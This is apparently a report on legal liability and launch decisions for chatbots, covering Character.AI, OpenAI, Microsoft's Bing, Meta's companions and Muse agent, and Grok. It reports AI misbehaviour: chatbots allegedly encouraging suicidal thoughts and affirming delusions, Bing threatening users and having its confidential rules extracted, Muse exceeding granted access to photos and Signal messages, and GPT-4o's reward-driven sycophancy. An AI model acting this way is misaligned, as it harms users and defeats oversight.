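A Google spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had neither built nor run any part of the start-up's app. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reported that Google also said it held only a licence and had no ownership stake.

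On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all the claims go ahead except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted two ways in which Google could be liable, but did not find that Google had done anything wrong. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

One way Google could be liable was as the supplier of a component. In Florida, a supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm, or if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the product and this makes the product defective and harmful. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Her allegation that the app used technology similar to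 LaMDA, which Google had made publicly available, would not have been enough on its own.

The other was aiding and abetting, which requires that a company know about someone else's wrong and give substantial help. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong is not enough, and neither is only selling a routine service. The judge contrasted Google with Twitter, which the US Supreme Court had cleared of aiding the terrorist group ISIS because ISIS used the platform like everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. She also alleged that Google's own researchers had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. The judge thought one could infer from this that Google knew the product was defective.

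Later evidence might have undermined that inference. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the court could not yet consider evidence of what Google or the start-up did about the problem after 2021. If either had dealt with it, Google might have won before trial.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, was dropped from the case early. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the claims against Alphabet. According to the order, though, Garcia had told the court three weeks earlier that she wished to drop Alphabet without giving up the right to sue it again. The case therefore doesn't show whether Alphabet could have been liable for Google's dealings with the start-up.

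Garcia's claims against Google rested on its technology, its cloud services and what its researchers knew, so its exposure had little to do with owning a stake. Microsoft has said that it receives information from OpenAI on safety and security. Under the actual-knowledge rule, if it learned of a serious defect and kept supplying computing power, it would be more exposed to an aiding claim than an investor that had never asked. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a strategic investor to ask fewer questions. But ignorance is no defence to a strict liability claim over a defective component, and an investor that learned of a defect and got it fixed would be in a better position than one that had ignored it.

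Other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's order, and the parties settled before anyone could test the allegations. On 7 January 2026 they told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" (quoted in Dawn). CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the settlement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed the Garcia case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The process seems to have taken longer, because *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the settlement and dismissal to October 2026.

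Google was a party to the settlement, but the companies did not disclose the terms. Google may have paid most of the money or none of it.

### What Character.AI could pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The families, Kentucky and Pennsylvania had all sued the company. Besides its legal problems, it blamed the high cost of developing its products, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*.

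After an auction in December, Character.AI chose a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, to take over its app for $24.7 million in cash. The company valued that bid at more than $32 million including non-cash items (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and on 3 December state attorneys general and a consumer data watchdog asked for the sale hearing to be delayed by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

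The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that it sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims. Anyone with a claim against the old company would then have to rely on the sale money and whatever else the company still owns. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, enough for at most seven awards of $6 million, the amount a jury gave one young woman in a social media case in 2026. The company must also pay lawyers and other creditors. A company with this little money and an app with 20 million users is very close to judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what courts award against it.

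Two years earlier, Google's deal had been worth about sixty times what the auction raised. If any of that money went to the start-up's shareholders, its creditors can now recover little of it unless someone can show, for example, that the payments left the company unable to pay its debts. An investor can therefore profit from a company that later cannot compensate the people it harmed, as long as the investor is paid first.

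A legal problem can also destroy an asset. The attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on that data, from the sale. Jones reported that they cited earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Smirks and Pangs has agreed not to take the accounts or data of users under 18. If the judge also excluded the models, the sale would probably raise less, and the creditors, including any family with an unpaid claim, would bear the loss.

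### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke the company's terms of service.

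The Raines also sued unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. They accuse the investors of pressing OpenAI to release its GPT-4o model early, which they say cut short its safety testing. Lawyers in California often include unnamed defendants so that they can add names after seeing internal documents. To win against an investor, the Raines would probably have to identify one who pressed for the early release, persuade the court that this investor owed their son a duty of care, and show that the early release contributed to his death. An investor who only asked when the product would ship seems fairly safe from liability.

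The other suit names Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, as a defendant. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then killed himself. In conversations he had posted online, ChatGPT agreed with his delusions that people were plotting against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued both companies that December. It alleged that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing.

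The estate treats Microsoft as a participant in the launch decision, much as Garcia treated Google as a participant in building the product, so its theory doesn't depend on Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. The outcome may depend on whether Microsoft could have stopped the release. FTC staff found rights to advance notice and consultation in such partnerships, but these would not prove that Microsoft had that power, because a company can be consulted and then ignored.

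OpenAI can argue that Adam Raine broke its terms of service, but Adams was a bystander who was not a party to her son's agreement with the company. A developer can't protect itself against claims like hers by changing its terms of service.

Neither suit had led to a reported verdict or settlement by early December 2026. Bereaved families and surviving users filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, and more followed through 2026. Lawyers for the family of Robert Morales, who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, said they planned to sue "ChatGPT, and its ownership structure".

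In these cases the harm is much easier to trace than with the swindler's letter, because the user's account often contains a record of the conversation that the family can bring to court. Proving that the conversation caused the death is harder, especially if the person was already ill or had looked for similar information elsewhere. So the chance that the company has to pay, q, is higher than for anonymous fraud but still well below one.

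### How small awards add up

No American jury verdict against a chatbot company for a user's death is available for estimating what such cases might cost. The closest substitute is *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a social media case in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a young woman, alleged that four companies had designed their platforms to be addictive and damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial without disclosing terms (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. Both companies have appealed.

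Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, or $4.2 million roughly every eleven minutes. Alphabet's was about $400 billion, or $1.8 million in less than three minutes. On its own, the award is far too small to influence a decision at either company.

But this was a test case, chosen to help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. About 1,600 plaintiffs have similar claims in the California proceeding, and more than 10,000 individuals and almost 800 school districts have sued across the country.

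| Successful claims | Cost to Meta at $4.2 million each | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One | $4.2 million | 0.002% |
| 1,600, the number in California | $6.7 billion | 3% |
| 10,000, roughly the national total | $42 billion | 21% |

The last row is much too high as a forecast. Some claimants did not sue Meta, many would lose, and companies usually settle large groups of claims for much less per claim than a jury's award. If Meta settled 10,000 claims for an average of $100,000 (an invented figure), it would pay $1 billion. That is 0.5% of a year's revenue, but still about 240 times its share of the K.G.M. award.

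Expected damages can make a product unprofitable before anyone sues. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million teenage users, and one in 10,000 of them later wins $6 million. The company would owe $6 billion, or $600 per user. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for its premium version, so an average user would have to pay for five years to cover the damages. A company that expected this would have a strong reason to keep teenagers off the product or make it safer for them. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from chatting with its characters, but by then it faced several lawsuits.

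Chatbot companies have reason to watch the K.G.M. appeals. A US law known as Section 230 generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff avoided that protection by suing over design features, such as endless scrolling, instead of posts. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has called that distinction illusory because the design consists of decisions about how to present other people's posts. The judge in the Garcia case also focused on design, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged defects, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025). If Meta and Google win on this point, chatbot companies would probably benefit less than social media platforms, because their own models write the words.

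### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest known payment in any of these disputes settles a copyright case rather than a personal injury claim. In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's offer of $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over pirated copies of their books. HWSW's *Fejet hajtott a Character.AI a Disney előtt* described it as the largest publicly announced copyright payout at the time. It came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Copyright owners have an easier task than bereaved families, because they can point to a particular copied book and US law lets them claim a set range of damages without proving how much they lost.

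Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion settlement. Days before announcing it, the company had announced a $13 billion funding round at a $183 billion valuation. The settlement was more than a tenth of the new money but only 0.8% of the company's value, so an investor who had put $1 billion into that round would have borne about $8 million of the cost through her shares. She may have lost less, because the lawsuit was public when she invested and the price could already have allowed for it. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1.5 billion about every eight days.

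For a fast-growing lab, then, even a record settlement can be a tolerable business expense. It would have destroyed Character.AI many times over.

### Costs paid and costs claimed

| Dispute | Known sum | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on a parent or investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and four related cases | Not public | Settled | Google joined the settlement, but its contribution is unknown |
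| Character.AI's bankruptcy | $44.7 million in cash from sales | Awaiting court approval | Creditors come first, so remaining shareholders may get little or nothing |
| Raine | None | No reported verdict or settlement | Claimed against unnamed investors |
| Adams | None | No reported verdict or settlement | Claimed against Microsoft |
| K.G.M. | $6 million | On appeal | Award against Meta and against Google, which Alphabet owns |
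| Authors against Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Settled, with preliminary approval in 2025 | All shareholders bear it through the value of their shares |

No court in these disputes has made an outside investor pay for a chatbot's harm from its own money. Investors have borne legal costs only through the value of their shares, which is how limited liability is supposed to work. Parent companies that run a chatbot business themselves bear its legal costs directly, but the awards so far are tiny compared with their revenue.

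The Adams case could change this for strategic investors. If the estate wins, a company that approves a partner's launch could owe damages whatever the size of its stake. But total damages would have to grow a great deal to rival the value of the business. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. At $6 million per case, Microsoft would have to lose more than 1,600 cases to pay out that much, though fewer losses would wipe out its profit from the business.

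## How have parent companies weighed launches against safety?

Damages have been so small that a large parent company that holds back a chatbot is probably worried about something other than damages. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's executives told staff about their concerns.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

In December 2022, Google still hadn't released LaMDA, the chatbot that Character.AI's founders had worked on. At a staff meeting that month, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which relayed a CNBC report. Google worried that the system would give answers that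 sounded legitimate but were badly wrong.

This caution also made commercial sense. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* pointed out that Google builds everything around its search engine. People use it because they trust its results, and a chatbot that invented facts under Google's name could damage that trust. Gizmodo contrasted Google with AI start-ups that had little to lose. OpenAI had no search business in 2022, so an embarrassing answer from ChatGPT did it much less harm.

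Google soon had a reason to hurry to protect the same search business, because people who can ask a chatbot may stop searching. Google reportedly called the situation a competitive "code red" and rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* bases this account on an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation.

Staff who tested Bard found that its advice on scuba diving and on landing a plane could kill someone. In February 2023 one of them wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 colleagues saw the message and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Alphabet's shares fell the same month after Bard made a factual error in a promotional demonstration. In March Jen Gennai, Google's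 AI governance lead, overruled her team, which had concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Google released a public preview soon afterwards.

Bloomberg also reported that Google had told its AI ethics staff "not to get in the way" of generative AI tools. Digital Trends noted that the company had promised in 2021 to double the size of that team. According to 9to5Google, Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, and Gennai said she was not the only one who decided to launch.

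All these accounts of the Bard decision rest on one Bloomberg article, which drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. Some staff disagreed with the critics and thought Google's checks were adequate and Bard was safer than other chatbots, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*. Overruling a disputed risk evaluation also isn't proof of recklessness, because somebody has to make the decision. Google released Bard only as a preview and warned users that it might display inaccurate information. The change of course is better evidence of haste, since Google's leaders had told staff only three months earlier that a chatbot could harm the company's reputation.

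Rivals' launches that winter increased competition and also made chatbots' mistakes familiar. By spring, as SiliconANGLE (2023) remarked in fairness to Google, anyone who had used ChatGPT or Bing's chatbot for research knew that they often state falsehoods with confidence. Bard's mistakes would therefore have looked more ordinary in March than in December. The gain from launching at once (G) had gone up, and the loss if something went wrong (L) had probably gone down. Bloomberg's evidence can't separate the two effects.

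### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft hoped to take the top spot in search from Google, AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior* reported. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, as a limited preview in more than 169 countries, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'*. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, but it offered the chatbot under its own name, so it had to decide for itself whether the product was ready.

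Within days, users were getting strange and sometimes threatening replies. One user, Marvin von Hagen, got the chatbot to reveal its internal name, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules.

By 18 February 2023, Microsoft had limited users of its Bing chatbot to five messages per conversation and 50 per day because the chatbot's strange responses arose mainly in long conversations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). On 21 February it raised the limits to six and 60 and promised to raise them further. The next day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* (2023) reported that the chatbot now stopped answering if a user mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney".

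Microsoft said it could not easily have found the problem with Bing Chat by itself. In a blog post quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*, the company wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate conversations, which was why it was running a public preview. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours and stray into personal subjects, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*.

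Software testing does have limits, but Microsoft had received at least one warning. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. Willison (2023) linked to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* and found in it all the behaviour that became notorious three months later. One reply from the chatbot included the sentence "I do not need or want your feedback." *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) also reported that the chatbot had rattled users months before its launch. The people who approved the launch may never have seen the forum complaint, so we can't conclude that they ignored it. They did have the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that posted offensive replies within days.

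Microsoft took only eleven days to release the product, discover the problem and cap the length of conversations, so it could have launched with the cap in place. That would have lost it little except the chance to impress early users with long conversations.

Releasing a product and fixing it in public works tolerably well if the worst outcome is an unpleasant conversation, but badly if the harm is irreversible. The families who later sued Character.AI and OpenAI over suicides, which no update could reverse, also complained about long, personal conversations.

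### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what behaviour staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots. One rule permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters article carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed such passages after Reuters asked about them.

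Meta called the rule an error. Markey, a US senator who had already asked Meta to keep minors off its chatbots, replied that it was inexplicable that this had ever happened. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, from another senator (Hawley, 2025), objected that Meta had retracted the rules only after they came to light, and demanded that it preserve its records. The rule may have been an error, since few people read 200 pages closely before approving them. If so, sign-off from several departments protected children much less than it seemed to.

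According to Reuters, internal Meta emails and messages made public on 26 January 2026 indicated that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, despite warnings from safety staff that these were capable of sexual interactions. The documents were some of those that Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, obtained through a lawsuit he filed against Meta in 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms.

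Staff had also objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block adults from creating these characters. Both accounts come from The Western Journal, a partisan conservative site relaying the Guardian.

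The same documents also indicate that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors, though he rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the AI unit's leaders had resisted. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reported that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the state had relied on selective information and given an inaccurate account.

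The reported messages concern whether minors could use companions at all and whether parents could switch them off. They don't connect Zuckerberg with the rule on romantic conversations. Meta's opponent in court chose which messages to file, and some of the messages are employees' accounts of what their leaders wanted, which are weaker evidence than an email from Zuckerberg himself would be.

It is harder to establish whether money influenced Zuckerberg. Torrez accused Meta of putting profits over children's safety, and a company that sells advertising gains when a chatbot keeps people in its apps. But according to the summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg had a different motive and wanted to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

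In March 2026 a jury in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported that in August a judge added $567 million and ordered the company to take measures to protect its youngest users. The total of $942 million is less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue, and it isn't a penalty for the chatbot decisions specifically, because the case was about Facebook and Instagram in general.

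### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users' posts on the social network X, which was a subsidiary of xAI in January 2026. In late 2025 users found that they could get Grok to undress people in photographs, including minors, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a law firm's chronology. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported.

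Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X in early January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ireland's regulator took up the matter with the European Commission, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to fines or to restrictions on X's service in Britain. Nolan wrote in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (2026) that the investigation risked starting a free-speech dispute with the United States. A company has less reason to fear a foreign fine if it expects its own government to take its side.

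Two days later, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Newswav reported that xAI also limited some image editing and creation to paying users. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said his government would not back down.

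X declined to comment on the investigation but said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Elon Musk claimed Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and he appeared to blame "adversarial hacking" for the images. That doesn't fit Simmons & Simmons' account, in which users simply typed a request.

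xAI restricted the feature so soon after the investigation began that it could probably have done so before people misused it. But a safer tool would have earned almost no extra revenue (R), because most of the victims weren't Grok's customers. They were people whose photographs somebody else had uploaded. The reasons to act came from regulators and the public outcry. The images were public, so there is good evidence of what Grok did, but much less about who at xAI had considered the risk beforehand.

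SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so it was not yet xAI's parent when xAI released the feature or later restricted it. Musk ran both companies and may already have been planning the merger, but there is no good evidence that this affected his decisions about Grok.

### Products that companies held back

Google announced in May 2026 that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model would arrive in June, but missed the date. Bloomberg reported that the model was weak at coding, that training on more programming examples had not helped enough, and that Google had restarted training, according to Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*. Google said it was testing the model with partners. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google might have shelved the model, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

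These accounts give no safety reason for the delay, so it can't count as restraint on safety grounds. It does show that Alphabet will hold back a flagship model for months if the model isn't good enough to sell, even though Alphabet's shares fell about 4% in a day on the news.

Meta did give safety as its reason that year for delaying Muse, a personal agent that connects to a user's email, calendar, payments and other apps and can send messages or book travel by itself. Meta also uses the name for its language models, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) shows that the delay concerned the agent.

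Zuckerberg wrote in a post on 15 September 2026 that Meta had held Muse back "for several months to focus on safety and security" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*, 2026). Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace across the industry a few days before. Zuckerberg replied that each lab could slow down without waiting for the others and had good reasons to do so. He argued that people won't use an agent that doesn't do what they ask, and that a lab faces significant liability if its models cause harm.

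His account of the delay is consistent with what Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, had already told Reuters a week earlier. Shah said the company postponed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Meta had added a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission. Each user's agent also runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. Still, both men speak for Meta, and a company can describe ordinary engineering trouble as caution.

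Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September. That week, employees were still reporting serious flaws. In one case, someone asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it bypassed its guardrails and exposed private iCloud photos.

By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Reuters had seen over two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done without being asked. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carried Reuters' findings. Muse told one employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. It reminded another to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and she wrote that she had never given Muse access to other apps.

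Meta called these "isolated incidents". It said that people grant the permissions Muse uses, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up. Hallucination may explain the bank balances, which Reuters couldn't confirm were real, but it doesn't explain the Signal message. Working with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, Reuters got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, through its access to notifications, and on an Apple laptop, through tools meant for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

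The delay itself probably cost Meta little. Muse is free in its basic form, and its cheaper subscription is $20 a month. If a tenth of the 10 million downloads had led to one (an invented and generous figure), five months of lost sales would come to $100 million, or about 0.05% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta was also still ahead of its competitors in November, so it hadn't lost its customers to a faster rival. Its willingness to wait under these conditions is weak evidence of what it would do if waiting meant losing the market.

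Zuckerberg's two incentives also look weaker after the launch. Users can't punish Meta for flaws they don't know about, and many of these flaws were visible only in posts on Meta's internal network. Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. This shifts to users some of the liability that Zuckerberg said would keep labs careful, though probably not liability to bystanders such as the sister whose message Muse read.

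### Does having more to lose make a parent careful?

A parent company with a valuable reputation can be more careful than a start-up, as people often assume, and still hurry when a rival threatens its main business. Its reputation gives it more to lose from a harmful launch (a higher L), while the threat gives it more to gain from launching soon (a higher G).

| Decision | What the product could damage | Threat to the main business | Course taken |
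|---|---|---|---|
| Google and LaMDA, to late 2022 | Trust in Google's search engine | None until ChatGPT | Waited |
| Google and Bard, March 2023 | Trust in Google's search engine | Serious | Launched a preview despite staff warnings |
| Microsoft and Bing, February 2023 | A search engine that trailed far behind Google's | None; Microsoft was the challenger | Launched, then imposed limits |
| Meta and AI companions, 2024 | Parents' trust in Meta's apps | No clear threat | Gave minors access despite staff warnings |
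| xAI and Grok's images, late 2025 | X's standing with regulators and the public | No clear threat | Restricted the feature after officials intervened |
| Meta and Muse, April to September 2026 | Users' trust in a new product | No clear threat | Waited about five months, then launched despite staff concerns |

Google is the best test of how competition affects caution, because little else about the company changed between December 2022 and March 2023. It was about as rich and had the same reputation to protect. Having a lot to lose made it cautious while it had no serious rival, but didn't keep it cautious once it had one.

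Microsoft as a whole doesn't fit either claim. It was among the richest companies in the world and nobody was threatening its main business, yet it hurried to launch its chatbot. Its choice makes more sense if we look at its search engine, where it was in much the same position as a start-up. Few people used the search engine, so a bad chatbot could do little damage to it, while a good one might win customers from Google.

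Neither claim explains why Meta gave minors access to companions in 2024 but held Muse back in 2026. One possible reason is that the victims were different. Adults who pay for an agent will probably leave if they catch it reading their messages, whereas parents may never see what a chatbot wrote to their child. Meta may also have become more worried about lawsuits. The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles came in March 2026, weeks before it postponed Muse, though nobody has shown that they influenced the decision.

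At Meta and xAI, one person's opinions may matter more than shareholders' interests. Zuckerberg has super-voting shares, and he reportedly saw companion chatbots as a question of choice and censorship. During the Grok affair, Musk wrote that the chatbot's adult setting should allow the nudity that American cinemas show in R-rated films. In these six cases, there is no evidence of a shareholder asking for a launch.

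Six decisions are too few to show how parent companies generally weigh launches against safety, and they probably make the companies look more hurried than they are. When a launch goes wrong, employees leak documents and lawyers demand them. If a company quietly drops a product because its testers found it dangerous, outsiders may never hear of it.

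## How have investor-funded labs weighed growth against safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to protect, and no parent company covers their losses. A bad year could make it hard to raise the money they have already promised to spend on computing, so they probably have more reason to hurry than Google or Meta. They also have reason to be careful, because almost all of their value depends on their models, and their shareholders could lose everything in a disaster. The best-documented case of a lab weighing growth against safety is OpenAI's GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, because employees, reporters and the company have all described decisions about it.

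### Testing GPT-4o in a week

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons or hack computers. It also adopted the Preparedness Framework to address catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework.

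The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and one of the three people who described the pressure anonymously said the party was planned "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

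OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week was enough to finish the tests, though he admitted it was not the best way to do them. His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested.

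The fallback was a sensible precaution. OpenAI could still launch on time after a bad result, with some loss of quality, so its leaders had less reason to explain the result away. But the fallback could work only if someone had time to understand the results, and the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that it would have little time.

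Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and nobody has reported that it failed. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards can be deployed. OpenAI published the card and its scorecard on 8 August, about three months after the launch, so outsiders could not check the model's ratings against this rule until then.

The Raine family and Suzanne Adams's estate both allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing short. The Post's report supports their claim about the schedule, but the tests it describes were for catastrophic risks. A second week of the same tests probably wouldn't have revealed what the chatbot might tell a suicidal teenager after months of conversation, so it would have done almost nothing to reduce that risk.

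Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." William Saunders, a former research engineer, said safety work was repeatedly rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, so he wasn't describing GPT-4o's final tests. Neither is reported to have blamed investors, and the Post does not explain why OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May.

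### Ratings that rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up because a reply agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal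 that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI then had to choose among many candidate versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that a handful scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI tried these on some of its users through A/B testing, an ordinary commercial method. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

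Before a launch, experts also spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH update felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The tests and users' reactions looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether the team's impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

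Users complained at once, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, a process that took about a day.

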